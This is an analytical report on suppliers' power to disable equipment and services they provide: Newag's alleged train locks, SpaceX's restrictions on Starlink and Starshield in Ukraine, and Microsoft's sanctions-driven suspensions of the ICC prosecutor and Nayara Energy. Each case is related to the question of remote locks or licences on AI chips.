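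BadCyber also reports that drivers could undo a lock by pressing the right sequence of buttons in the cab. After the press reported that SPS had got a train running, a software update removed this option.

### Automatic locks and a modem

All the locks that the researchers described acted automatically, without a command or a network connection. Whoever wrote the conditions that triggered them, possibly years earlier, controlled the shutdown, as with a chip that shuts down when it leaves an approved country. An automatic lock leaves no record of an order to stop a particular train on a particular day, so investigators have to infer its purpose from the conditions.

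On one train, the researchers found a device connected to a mobile-phone modem. The on-board computer was sending it information about whether the train was locked, and removing the device did not stop anything else from working. This suggests that someone could monitor the lock remotely, but it does not show that anyone could set it remotely, and the researchers reported no case of that.

### Newag's denial

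In its 2025 white paper *Czy polska kolej jest bezpieczna?* ("Is Polish rail safe?"), Newag states that it never introduced anything intended to make trains fail or to prevent competitors from servicing them. It blames the operator and SPS. According to Newag, the operator never bought a licence for the control software and chose a workshop on price alone. Newag says SPS then took on the work without checking that it had the software it needed, and hired hackers when it could have asked for a licence.

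Newag also says it saw signs of tampering early. On 26 May 2022, after analysing data from one train's recorder, it told SPS that someone had interfered with the train's software. SPS denied this the next day. In June, Newag told prosecutors it suspected someone had interfered with a train's distance record. When the researchers went public in December 2023, Newag suggested that its competitors might have altered the software.

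The dates don't fit this explanation well. According to BadCyber, trains were already failing when SPS hired Dragon Sector. Newag's own chronology records that on 2 June 2022 the operator reported faults that had arisen on two trains before it sent them for overhaul. SPS's mechanics could hardly have caused those faults, but a lock triggered by a long standstill could have.

Newag later abandoned part of the accusation. In its lawsuit against the researchers, which Woźniak quotes, it states that they installed no modified software. This matches the researchers' own description of the repair. The control computer stores its program and its settings in different kinds of memory, and they changed only settings, because new software would have needed safety certification before the trains could carry passengers. The date lock on 31WE-015 was part of the program, so they left it in place.

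Newag had a legal reason for this concession. In case C-13/20, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a lawful purchaser of a program may decompile it (turn it back into readable form) to correct errors, including by disabling a function. Newag argues that the researchers changed only a stored value, which corrected no error, so they had no right to decompile anything. Woźniak compares this to saying that a mechanic who tightened one screw did not need to understand the engine. Whether or not Newag's argument succeeds in court, it is hard to reconcile with the suggestion that Dragon Sector wrote the locks.

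This doesn't prove that Newag wrote the locks, and Newag says that its source code contains no such function. But it says the hackers knew they were infringing its copyright because the trains displayed a warning. According to Woźniak, the warning seems to have appeared when a train moved after standing for more than 21 days, the same limit that triggered the lock. The warning was on the cab display and the lock was in the control computer, which is a separate system. If Newag programmed the warning and someone else programmed the lock, it is odd that both used the same limit.

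Newag's best evidence is an audit it commissioned. In May 2026, wPolityce's *Newag vs. Matysiak. Gigant zabrał głos ws. immunitetu posłanki* reported Newag's statement that an expert from a scientific institution had examined the Impuls software and had not confirmed the locks. The audit's value depends on which trains and software versions the expert examined, since Dragon Sector itself found nothing unusual in five trains. SPS was paying Dragon Sector, but the national computer emergency team, CERT Polska, considered the group's conclusions trustworthy.

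Newag also argues that it had no motive, because maintenance is only about 5% of its business and breakdowns damage its reputation. The argument about reputation is a good one, but the argument about maintenance is weaker, because 5% of a large company's business can still be worth protecting, and every train needs an overhaul after a million kilometres.

### The lawsuits and investigations

Newag has sued SPS and the Dragon Sector researchers in two courts. It is seeking more than 6.4 million złoty in Warsaw for copyright infringement and unfair competition, and more than 5.1 million in Gdańsk, mainly for damage to its reputation, according to Spider's Web's *Polski producent pociągów pozywa hakerów. Firma ma tupet po tym co robiła* (2026). The Warsaw hearings began in August 2024, when the judge refused Newag's request to hold the trial in private. *Litigation over IT scandal involving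 Newag trains begins* (Krechetov and Savenkova, 2024) reported that SPS was preparing a counterclaim for an apology and for the cost of the idle trains. No judgment in either case had been reported by early December 2026.

Newag says it brought these suits to defend its copyright and passengers' safety. A lawyer at the Stefan Batory Foundation, a Polish civil-society organisation, told Woźniak that the first suit seemed meant to discourage public debate. Newag had also asked the Internal Security Agency to put everyone who attended the researchers' conference talk under special surveillance. It tried to sue Paulina Matysiak, a member of parliament who had raised the matter there, but a court in Tarnów rejected the suit because of her immunity, according to wPolityce's *Chcą odebrać immunitet Matysiak!*. Newag then asked parliament to lift her immunity.

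Prosecutors in Kraków are running a criminal inquiry into whether someone deceived the users of several dozen Newag trains and so caused them financial loss, as Bilewicz (2024), then Poland's acting national prosecutor, told the speaker of parliament. The suspected offences include fraud and computer fraud. In May 2026 the inquiry was still open and no Newag employee faced charges, according to Do Rzeczy's *Polska firma chce odebrania immunitetu poseł Matysiak*. The state's anti-corruption bureau (CBA) has been checking a contract for 17 Newag trains since March 2024, according to its *Inspection of the contract for the supply of electric multiple units*.

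SPS complained to the competition authority on 28 July 2022. Newag says that the authority extended its review twice, found no irregularities and treated the matter as a civil dispute about the operator's access to the software. It also says the authority already had a report containing the workshop coordinates at that stage. Spider's Web writes that the authority opened explanatory proceedings, a preliminary step in which it gathers information without accusing a company, but does not say when or with what result. The authority is not known to have moved on to a full case, in which it would have to apply the legal tests for abuse of a dominant position.

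More than four years after the first failures, the main evidence for the locks is still the researchers' analysis, which CERT Polska found credible and Newag disputes. No court, prosecutor or regulator has publicly found that Newag installed the locks.

### Why the locks looked like bad repairs

Mechanics had just taken the trains apart, so bad workmanship was the obvious explanation. SPS looked even worse because its contract allowed 60 working days for each train, and seven months after signing it still had one it could not start. Newag could start the trains, which seemed to confirm that the manufacturer was competent and the cheaper workshop was not. A lock that acts only at a competitor's workshop will always make the competitor look incompetent to a customer who compares the two.

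The false compressor fault would also have misled mechanics into checking a part that worked. Differences between the trains hid the cause too, because two trains could stop for unrelated reasons and the failures could look like bad luck.

The researchers needed physical access to go further. SPS gave them a stranded train, two spare on-board computers and some of the computer manufacturer's programming tools, which could load new software but could not copy out the software already installed. One of the spares stopped responding when they loaded an old version of the software. They eventually found a debugging interface, a connection that engineers use for testing, and copied the memory through it byte by byte. They also had to improve Ghidra, a program for analysing software without its source code, to handle the computer's unusual processor.

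The team then compared memory from working and stranded trains and found that certain values were set in one group and zero in the other. After about two months, they found a combination that should let a train run, with less than a day left before the operator was expected to cancel SPS's contract. Their last working spare burned out that night. They repaired it with parts from the other spare, took it to the workshop by train, corrected a value they had forgotten, and got the Impuls to start at 8:42 a.m., 48 minutes before the operator's representatives were due.

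Finding out why the trains had stopped took months more. The most persuasive discovery was the coordinates in the computer, which marked the boundaries of a competitor's workshop and could not have come from a worn part or a careless mechanic. The researchers presented their findings in December 2023, about 20 months after the first failures.

### What the owner of a locked AI chip could prove

Dragon Sector could read the trains' software once it had copied the memory, but the owner of an AI chip might not be able to do the same. Manufacturers usually disable debugging interfaces on the chips they sell, and if the firmware is encrypted, a copy taken from the circuit board is unreadable without a key stored inside the chip. Extracting that key can require specialised laboratory equipment and destroy several chips, so a small cloud company probably could not afford to try, though a large one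 could.

If firmware is signed, an owner who can read it still cannot run a corrected version. The researchers unlocked most trains by changing stored settings, but a chip designer could protect those settings too. An owner could then prove that a lock exists and still be stuck with it, like the operator of 31WE-015, whose train still stops every November even though the operator knows why.

However, signatures would make it easier to prove who was responsible. Newag's control computers accepted any software loaded onto them, so the company could suggest that outsiders had altered its code. If a chip runs only signed firmware, and an attestation record shows which version was running when the chip stopped, the designer could blame an outsider only by admitting that someone had stolen its signing key. The owner would need to have saved those records before the dispute began.

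Without readable code, the owner could still experiment. Suppose a company suspects that its chips stop working in one particular building. It takes twenty identical chips, moves ten, chosen at random, there and leaves the rest where they are. If ten chips failed for reasons unrelated to location, the probability that they would be exactly the ten it moved is 1 in 184,756. That result would almost rule out chance but not bad cooling or an unstable power supply, so the company would have to repeat the test with different servers and cables. A company with thousands of identical chips could do this far more easily than SPS could with a few trains that all ran different software.

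Experiments work best when the machine itself contains a fixed rule for shutting down. If a chip needs an operating licence, the reason for stopping it may exist only on the supplier's server or in an official's email, and even fully readable firmware would show only that no licence arrived. The trains' software contained the addresses of the workshops it was supposed to act against, but a supplier that refused licences to customers who bought from AMD would not need to put AMD's name in the chip. To learn the reason, the owner would have to get the supplier's internal records through a court or persuade an employee to talk.

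Delay would also cost much more. At $5.60 per chip per hour, 10,000 idle H100s would waste about $80 million in the two months that Dragon Sector needed to start its first train. Few owners would wait that long for proof if the supplier offered to restore the chips in return for a concession. Any researchers they hired could face a suit like Newag's, and Nvidia's driver licence forbids users to bypass technical limits in its software. European owners could cite the ruling in C-13/20, but that ruling protects a lawful purchaser of the program, and Newag argues that the railway does not qualify because it bought the trains without a licence for their control software.

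## Starlink in Ukraine: one company's control over equipment in a war

Unlike Newag, which denies writing the locks in its trains, SpaceX openly controls where and how people can use Starlink, its satellite internet service. Ukraine's army has relied on Starlink since soon after Russia invaded in February 2022. The American company, which Elon Musk runs, has since cut off Russian troops at Ukraine's request, but it has also limited Ukraine's use of the service against Ukraine's wishes. It is often unclear whether SpaceX or the US government made the decision.

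### How SpaceX can limit a terminal

A Starlink terminal is a dish about the size of a pizza box that connects its user to satellites in low orbit. The user may own the dish, but SpaceX runs the satellites and decides which dishes can connect to them.

SpaceX's internal coverage map divides the ground into hexagonal cells. If engineers turn off a cell, every terminal in it loses its connection, whoever owns it. SpaceX can also block a particular terminal by its identifier, or disconnect any terminal that moves too fast, which would cut off a dish on a fast drone but not one on a hospital roof.

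### The refusal near Crimea

In September 2022, Ukraine was reportedly preparing to attack Russian warships at Sevastopol, a port in Russian-occupied Crimea. Walter Isaacson wrote in his 2023 biography of Elon Musk that Musk had ordered his engineers to turn off Starlink coverage there. Musk replied that Starlink had never covered the area and that he had rejected an emergency request to extend it. In a post quoted in SBS's *'Ignorance and a big ego'*, he wrote that agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war and conflict escalation". Isaacson later conceded that his account was flawed.

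On the corrected account, SpaceX declined to extend coverage to a new area and did not disable any service Ukraine already had. A company can normally do this unless a contract obliges it to serve the area. Musk later said that US sanctions on Crimea barred him from providing coverage there without government approval. Still, a military operation had depended on his answer to an urgent message, and Mykhailo Podolyak, an adviser to Ukraine's president, thought the refusal itself was harmful because it had spared Russian ships.

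### The order to cut coverage around Kherson

Reuters (2025) reported a more serious case from the same autumn, when Ukraine was retaking territory around the southern city of Kherson. Three people familiar with the order said Musk told a senior engineer, Michael Nicolls, to cut coverage in Kherson and other areas, including part of Donetsk province. On or around 30 September 2022, staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Drones watching Russian forces lost their connection, and artillery units that used Starlink to aim struggled to hit their targets. A Ukrainian military official said this caused an attempt to surround Russian troops in the town of Beryslav to fail, although Ukraine later took the town.

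A SpaceX spokesperson called the report "inaccurate" but did not identify an error. Musk did not respond, though he had written four months earlier, "We would never do such a thing." The evidence for the outage is stronger than the evidence that Musk ordered it, because two named Ukrainians who were in the region described the outage, while the sources for his order are all unnamed. One of the Ukrainians said the outage lasted several hours, and the other said several days.

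Reuters could not establish why Musk gave the order. The three people believed he feared that Ukraine's advance would provoke a Russian nuclear attack, a fear some senior US officials shared. That is a serious reason, and a private company has some claim not to take part in what it sees as a step towards nuclear war. But if the report is right, SpaceX cut off troops in the middle of an operation without warning or explanation. Ukrainian officials made panicked calls to the Pentagon and learned little. Like the mechanics at SPS, the soldiers did not know whether they were dealing with a fault, sabotage or somebody's decision. Cutting them off without fair process would be an abuse even if Musk's motive was good.

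### What the Pentagon's contract changed

SpaceX decided which Starlink cells to turn off in Ukraine in 2022, and neither paying for a dish nor owning one gave anyone a say. Poland had bought 11,700 terminals for Ukraine by that October, according to Fortune (2022). On 14 October, SpaceX told the Pentagon that it could no longer fund the service, as The Kyiv Independent reported, and Musk dropped the demand for money a day later. In February 2023, SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said that the company had never meant Ukraine to use Starlink offensively and had taken steps to prevent it. She did not describe the steps, and Fortune (2023) described Ukrainians as puzzled and somewhat angry.

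The Pentagon signed an agreement in mid-2023 to pay for Starlink coverage in Ukraine. Its terms are secret, but the research firm Quilty Space estimates its value at $537 million. The agreement gave SpaceX a large customer that could sue it or withhold other business, which should have made it harder for Musk to cut the service on his own.

But that customer was the US government, and Ukraine was only the user, so the contract gave Washington influence over Ukraine as well as over SpaceX. The same is true of Starshield, a more secure version of the service that SpaceX developed for governments and runs through the Starlink satellites. Ukraine's army receives it under US government contracts.

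### The threat reported during the minerals talks

In February 2025, the United States was pressing Ukraine for access to its critical minerals. Shalal and Roulette's *Exclusive-US could cut Ukraine's access to Starlink internet services over minerals* cited three people who said that US negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Starlink. It came up after President Volodymyr Zelensky rejected a first American proposal, and again when he met the US envoy Keith Kellogg. Ukrinform's *U.S. may cut Ukraine's access to Starlink over minerals deal* reports that, according to one source, the Americans had warned of an "imminent shutoff" without a deal. The Kyiv Independent's *US threatens to shut off Starlink if Ukraine won't sign minerals deal* notes that Musk denied the report.

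Ukraine kept its access and signed a minerals agreement at the end of April. It had many other reasons to sign, including its need for American weapons, so the agreement does not show that the threat worked or that anyone made it. But the threat would have been strong. Musk had written in March that Ukraine's "entire front line would collapse if I turned it off." If Ukraine's leaders agreed, even a 1% chance of a shutdown would have justified a large concession.

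The negotiators may not have had the power to carry out such a threat. The US government could have stopped paying under its own contract. But Poland had by then bought about 25,000 terminals, roughly half of all the terminals in Ukraine, and was paying their subscriptions. To cut those off too, the US government would have needed either Musk's cooperation or a legal order, such as a sanction or an export restriction. Ukraine could not safely assume that Musk would refuse, because he was advising President Trump at the time. If the report is accurate, the threat was an attempted abuse, because nobody had supplied Starlink to Ukraine to obtain minerals.

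### Blocking Russian terminals

In early 2026, SpaceX used its control over Starlink terminals to help Ukraine. US sanctions bar Russia from buying or using Starlink, but Russian troops had been getting terminals for years. According to *The untold story of Ukraine's Starlink crisis* (Khimich, 2026), they used the terminals at scale to guide attack drones from December 2025, and on 26 January one such drone circled over Kyiv for several hours. After Ukraine complained, SpaceX made terminals in the country restart if they travelled faster than 90 kilometres an hour for two minutes.

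Since 2 February, a terminal has worked in Ukraine only if its identifier is on a whitelist, an arrangement close to an operating licence. Ukraine's government compiles the list and SpaceX enforces it. Civilians can register their terminals at post offices, and businesses and the armed forces have separate channels.

Russian terminals failed in large numbers around 5 February. Kent, Vlasova and colleagues (2026) reported in *Ukrainian Defense Ministry says Starlink terminals used by Russia in Ukraine* that an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister called this a catastrophe for Russia and said that command of its troops had collapsed. However, one officer at the front said in The Kyiv Independent's *Starlink 'catastrophe' for Russia as Musk shuts down access across front line* that Russian assaults had slowed but not stopped, and another had noticed no difference.

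The whitelist also blocked some Ukrainian soldiers and approved terminals it should have excluded. A Ukrainian officer wrote that the shutdown had left two of her combat positions without communication, and the defence minister's adviser acknowledged problems among soldiers who had not submitted lists of their private terminals. Ukraine later found that a Russian agent had registered more than 1,000 terminals. Licences for AI chips would have a similar weakness, because a cryptographic check cannot detect whether someone lied to obtain the approval.

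Even so, this is the clearest example of the power being used properly. It served a purpose that US sanctions already required, the rule was public, and lawful users who lost service could register to get it back. Ukraine and SpaceX also wanted the same thing. But the whitelist covers every terminal in the country, so Ukraine's government can now disconnect its own citizens by leaving them off it. The new speed limit also made ordinary Starlink much less useful for Ukraine's drones, which increased the drones' dependence on Starshield.

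### A speed limit on Ukraine's own drones

On the night of 13 October 2026, Starshield terminals in Ukraine began losing their connection when moving faster than about 100 miles (161 kilometres) an hour. There was no warning, according to TechRadar's *Ukraine launches even more Starlink drones despite a 100mph limit* (2026). Troops with stationary terminals barely noticed. The limit mainly affected long-range strike drones and interceptors. The strike drones, which hit Russian supply lines 50 to 200 kilometres away, fly at about twice the limit. The interceptors chase Russia's jet-powered drones, and Ukrainian sources say their terminals must work at 450 kilometres an hour or more.

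Accounts of who ordered the limit conflict:

- Two US officials and a Western official said that the order came from inside the White House and reached the Pentagon as a message that Starshield needed to be slowed, in a Reuters report carried as The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*.
- The *Wall Street Journal*, in an article republished as Mint's *How Starlink limits force Ukraine to fight with the brakes on*, reported that Musk ordered it.
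- The *Telegraph* reported that Musk had suggested the idea to Trump, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Pentagon watchdog rejects bipartisan plea to investigate Starlink disruption, AP reports*.
- Musk said that the US government owns and controls Starshield, so the military and ultimately the president decide any limits.
- Trump told reporters, "it wasn't me, and I don't think it was Elon", and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said that the Pentagon had issued no directive.
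- Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, denied that the White House had given an order and said that Starlink's speed was Musk's decision under a private commercial contract.

The three press reports could all be true if Musk made the suggestion, someone in the White House approved it and Musk then told his engineers to act. The official statements are harder to reconcile, because together they rule out everyone who could have set the limit. Some of the confusion comes from Starlink and Starshield sharing satellites. Rubio was talking about Starlink and Musk about Starshield, so each could say the other was responsible.

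The timing suggests political pressure, though no official has confirmed this. Four days earlier, at a meeting in Miami, American envoys had told Ukraine that they were frustrated by its attacks on Russian oil refineries. Trump blamed those attacks for high energy prices. Ukraine does not use Starlink for them, as Cybernews' *Who cut Ukraine's Starshield access, disrupting drone defense?* points out, so a speed limit could only have stopped them indirectly, by hurting Ukraine elsewhere until it gave way.

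Full speed returned on 24 October, after members of both parties in Congress protested. Trump had told Musk three days earlier to lift the limit, according to the *Wall Street Journal*. CBS News' *Ukraine says Starlink speeds restored as Elon Musk admits SpaceX throttled service* (2026) reported that Musk acknowledged the throttling on 24 October. He said that Ukraine had broken the terms of service by using the civilian version of Starlink for offensive drone strikes, which Ukraine denies. His explanation does not account for the limit on Starshield, the military version.

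Ukrainian drone units say the limit returned on 10 November. SpaceX replied, "This is false. There has been no change," according to The Kyiv Independent's *US Democrats direct Musk to preserve records on Ukraine's Starlink restriction* (2026). By late November the limit applied only over Russian-occupied territory, according to two Ukrainian military sources in The Kyiv Independent's *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories*. This narrower version fits Musk's objection to lethal strikes better than the October one, because it leaves most air defence unaffected. Zelensky objects that it treats occupied land as if it were not Ukraine's. On 2 December, Ukraine's foreign minister said speeds were still limited, while Rubio said he had tested Starlink the evening before and it worked, according to UA.News' *Sybiga Announced Speed Limits for Starlink in Ukraine*.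 Both statements can be true, since the limit does not affect a stationary terminal.

One pilot described the effect to the *Wall Street Journal* as "a gradual loss of efficiency". Drones fly slower, Russia shoots down more of them, and the connection sometimes fails even below the speed limit. A partial slowdown of AI chips could be just as hard to identify.

Ukraine has had no formal means of appeal. When nine senators asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate, he referred them to the Air Force. Two senior Democrats then told SpaceX to keep its network logs and any record of who authorised the limits, according to International Business Times Australia's *Senate Democrats Order Elon Musk to Preserve Starlink Records*. Democrats in Congress plan an investigation from January 2027. House members from Silicon Valley demanded an inquiry in a letter (U.S. House of Representatives,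 2026). They wrote that either a contractor had made life-and-death decisions by itself or the president had restricted an ally's military communications. They thought either would give foreign customers reason to distrust American technology.

### The search for another network

European governments and Ukraine began looking for substitutes well before October 2026. Within two weeks of the minerals report, the French satellite company Eutelsat was in talks with the EU about supplying Ukraine, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe (2025). But Eutelsat's OneWeb network had about 600 satellites in low orbit when Starlink had about 7,000, and OneWeb terminals cost more. The EU does not expect its own network, IRIS², until 2029. After the October limits, the Finnish satellite company Iceye announced a partnership with Nokia and Ukraine's defence ministry to study an independent Ukrainian system,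 the news site LB.ua reported.

Some Ukrainian units now use HiSKY, an Israeli service that also works inside Russia, but it needs specialists and so suits only the most valuable missions. Others pass radio signals from drone to drone or use mobile-phone networks, which Russia can jam more easily. Changing the equipment on a drone built for Starlink often means sending it back to the factory. Poland's foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, told Reuters in 2025 that governments want the best product at the best price in peacetime but need duplicate systems in war. Ukraine had bought the best product and built around it, and could not stop fighting to change supplier.

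### Why an AI chip is different

A Starlink terminal is useless without SpaceX's satellites, and any satellite operator has to be able to decide which terminals to serve, if only to charge for the service. Once a company has bought an H100 and has working software for it, the chip needs electricity and cooling but no signal from Nvidia, so the Starlink case is not evidence that Nvidia can disable the chips it has sold. A company that rents chips through a cloud account is in a position much closer to Ukraine's, because the provider can cut off its access.

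SpaceX also has a better argument for refusing to take part than a chipmaker would. Its satellites carry the signal that guides a drone to its target, and Russia has warned that such satellites may become legitimate targets. *Moscow views SpaceX's Starlink as a grave threat* (Mascaro, Madhani and Binkley, 2026) reports that two NATO countries' intelligence services suspect Russia is developing a weapon against the satellites. A chipmaker has usually finished its part in the customer's work when it delivers the chip, so it could not easily claim that every later use needed its consent.

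An operating licence would remove much of this difference, but only because someone had designed the chip to need one.

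## Microsoft, the International Criminal Court and Nayara Energy: sanctions carried out by a supplier

Sanctions can lead a supplier to cut off its customers. In 2025, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court lost his Microsoft email account after the United States put him on a sanctions list, and Microsoft suspended services to the Indian oil refiner Nayara Energy after the European Union sanctioned it. The sanctions made it illegal, or at least risky, for Microsoft to keep serving these customers, and it already had the means to stop. There is no public sign that the United States or the European Union told Microsoft to close a particular account.

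### The prosecutor's email

The International Criminal Court (ICC), in The Hague, tries people accused of war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. In November 2024 it issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his former defence minister, Yoav Gallant. On 6 February 2025, President Trump ordered sanctions against people who take part in the court's efforts to prosecute Americans or citizens of allies that have not accepted its jurisdiction. The first person sanctioned was Karim Khan, the court's British chief prosecutor.

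In May 2025, Quell reported for the Associated Press that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider (*Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work*, 2025). Her sources were court staff, and Microsoft did not respond to her request for comment.

Microsoft later stated that it had been in touch with the court since February, "throughout the process that resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official", and had never stopped or suspended its services to the ICC. Its president, Brad Smith, repeated the denial in June, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. The denial is compatible with Quell's report, since one official could lose his account while the rest of the court kept theirs. But the word "disconnection" does not show who decided to disconnect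 him.

Microsoft's accounts of who decided to cut off Khan's email have varied. Satariano and Smialek (2025) reported in the *New York Times* that Microsoft had suspended the account, said it had consulted the court, and had since changed its policy. Digital Watch's *Microsoft allegedly blocked the email of the Chief Prosecutor* reports instead that Microsoft denied blocking the account and said the court itself had moved Khan to Proton. A Microsoft representative told a British parliamentary committee that the decision was the court's. The company then apologised for an inaccuracy and asked for a correction, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*. In the correction, Microsoft repeated that it was in contact with the court throughout, which doesn't establish who made the decision.

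The ICC is unlikely to have wanted to take email away from its own chief prosecutor. If its staff did close the account, they probably did so because Microsoft had told them it could no longer serve him, or because they feared losing everyone else's accounts. Whoever closed the account, the sanctions were the cause, and the dispute is about how much choice Microsoft had.

### Nayara Energy's suspension

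Nayara Energy's refinery at Vadinar, on India's west coast, has about 8% of the country's refining capacity, according to S&P Global. The EU sanctioned Nayara on 18 July 2025 as part of a package against Russia, mainly because the Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13% of Nayara, WorldECR (2025) reported.

Microsoft then cut off Nayara's access to email, Teams messaging and other products. The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025) reports Nayara's complaint that it could not reach its own data, although it had paid for its licences in full. Nayara asked the Delhi High Court for an interim injunction to restore the services.

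The court issued notice of the petition on Monday 28 July, and Microsoft restored full access at 10 a.m. on Wednesday 30 July, before the hearing, according to Rediff (2025). Rediff also dates the suspension to that Monday, but it may have started earlier, because Nayara would otherwise have had to get a petition before a judge within hours. The judge recorded that the immediate problem was over, left Nayara free to return to court, and told Microsoft to deal with any further concerns. Nayara called this a decision in its favour, but the judge no longer needed to rule on whether Microsoft had been entitled to suspend access.

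Microsoft gave few reasons in public. Its spokesperson said it was committed to supporting customers in India and worldwide and was in discussions with the EU, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of*. Nayara blamed "Microsoft's unilateral interpretation" of the sanctions, as quoted in WorldECR's *EU-sanctioned Indian refiner sues Microsoft over service suspension* (2025). The quick reversal gives that complaint some support. Nayara was still under sanctions on the Wednesday, so Microsoft had either decided it could lawfully serve the company after all or concluded that the legal risk was greater in India than in Europe.

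The refinery also cut its output that month. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes the cut to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts, so the loss of email does not seem to have been the reason.

### From a sanctions list to a closed account

The process starts when a government puts a name on a sanctions list. Under Trump's order, the Secretary of State chooses whom to add, in consultation with the Treasury and the Attorney General. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) publishes the names.

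Once someone is listed, no American person or company may provide them with "funds, goods, or services", according to OFAC's *International Criminal Court-Related Sanctions Regulations* (2025), which reprint the order. The ban covers American companies' foreign branches and subsidiaries, so it applies even if the customer's data are in Amsterdam. It also overrides contracts signed before the order, so a customer who has paid in advance cannot hold the supplier to the contract.

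The penalties give suppliers a strong reason to comply. A wilful violation is a crime under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. Civil penalties do not require intent and are capped by the statute at the greater of $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, before adjustment for inflation.

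These penalties are out of proportion to what a supplier earns from one user. Suppose an email account brings in $50 a month, or $600 a year. If the supplier had about a one in 400 chance of paying a $250,000 penalty, the expected cost would about equal the year's revenue. The supplier therefore has good reason to drop a customer whose position is doubtful, and it loses very little if it was too careful.

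Companies that the American ban does not bind show the same caution. The order lets the US government list a foreigner for giving "technological support" to someone already listed, and a listed company would lose its American suppliers and banks. In September 2026, before the United States had listed the ICC itself, the Dutch cloud and secure-email company ProcoliX gave up its contracts with the court, according to the Russian trade site CNews. Cybernews' *US sanctions on the ICC strengthen the case for European tech sovereignty* reports that Autistici/Inventati, an Italian hosting collective, lost its internet domain, its PayPal account and an account at an Italian bank after the US State Department listed it as a terrorist group in August, although Italy had not. The collective announced within days that it was closing.

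EU sanctions reach less far abroad. EU companies must use their "best efforts" to stop foreign companies they own or control from undermining the sanctions on Russia, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq. That duty falls on European parent companies, and Microsoft's parent company is American. Microsoft's European subsidiaries must obey EU sanctions and may have helped serve Nayara, but Nayara could reasonably argue that Microsoft went further than EU law required.

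Nobody has to hear the user's case before the supplier closes the account. The supplier checks names against a list and has no authority to consider whether a name belongs there. A listed person can ask OFAC to reconsider, or go to an American court, but only after the listing has taken effect. OFAC's regulations also make any court judgment void to the extent that it concerns frozen property, unless OFAC has licensed it. An order from a Dutch judge to restore Khan's account would therefore have left Microsoft facing penalties in the United States. Nayara's petition in Delhi concerned European sanctions, which may help to explain why it brought results so quickly.

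### The sanctions on the court itself

On 9 October 2026, the United States put the whole court on its sanctions list. The same day, it issued four general licences, which are standing permissions for certain kinds of transaction. The broadest lets American companies continue or wind down routine dealings with the court, such as rent, insurance and salaries, until 7 April 2027, according to National Law Review's *U.S. Sanctions the International Criminal Court Itself*. The State Department has said it may adjust this 180-day period depending on whether the court's member countries make "meaningful progress" on American concerns.

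This gives Washington much the same leverage as an operating licence would. The court loses nothing at first, but its members know when the permission expires and what might persuade Washington to extend it.

The second licence covers email, cloud storage, cybersecurity and office software, and has no end date. Peter Harrell, a sanctions specialist at Georgetown University quoted by Cybernews, thinks it was meant to avoid giving Europeans another reason to leave American technology companies. He is probably right, since Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, had reportedly told American diplomats the previous July to push back against European talk of a "kill switch". The licence is some evidence that fear of losing customers restrains the government as well as its companies. However, OFAC reserves the right to exclude anyone from a licence, and this one does not cover judges and prosecutors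 whom the United States has listed individually, so Khan could not use it to get his account back.

### Why a lawful order may still be an abuse

A supplier that disables a customer's equipment for its own commercial advantage has no public authority to cite, whereas Trump cited a statute, declared the national emergency that it requires, and published his reasons. He argues that the court has no jurisdiction over the United States or Israel because neither has joined it. The court claims jurisdiction over crimes committed on its members' territory, whatever the nationality of the accused. American voters can replace a president who uses sanctions badly, and American judges can review a decision to sanction someone. Microsoft gained nothing from Khan's loss and would have broken the law by ignoring the sanctions.

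A lawful order can still be an abuse if it has an improper purpose or follows an unfair process, and the court's supporters allege both. The Coalition for the ICC's *Open Letter to the European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen* (2026) calls the sanctions unlawful and an attack on the independence of justice. The statute is meant for an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad, and the court's supporters do not accept that an arrest warrant is one. The State Department has said openly that it wants to cripple the court's ability to operate. Since the stated purpose is the actual one, the dispute is about whether any government should use its control of suppliers to stop a court.

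The complaint about process is easier to assess. A judge whom the United States has sanctioned can ask to be taken off the list, but the US government decides, and she might have to try its officials. She cannot vote that government out, and her supplier will not argue her case. American courts offer some independent review, but it comes late, and her account stays closed in the meantime.

The EU listed Nayara to reduce Russia's oil income during a war, a more widely accepted purpose than that of the American sanctions on Khan. But an Indian employee who could not open her email had no more say in European policy than Khan had in American policy.

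### Promises and blocking laws

On 30 April 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, promised in a blog post quoted by Fortune that the company would "promptly and vigorously contest" any government order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe. He said in Brussels that "we will go to court". Geek News Central's *Microsoft President Brad Smith says the company will take US to court* (2025) adds that Microsoft would add a binding clause to its contracts with European governments and the European Commission, but describes the clause as keeping open the option to sue.

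Microsoft's promise to go to court would not have covered either of the 2025 cases. The sanctions on Khan required an end to services for one man, not a halt to cloud operations in Europe, and the ICC is neither a European government nor part of the Commission. Nayara is in India, and the EU itself had issued the sanctions. Even where the promise applies, Microsoft could lose, and service would stop during the case unless a judge suspended the order. The promise still has some value, because a government may hesitate to issue an order if it expects Microsoft to challenge it in open court.

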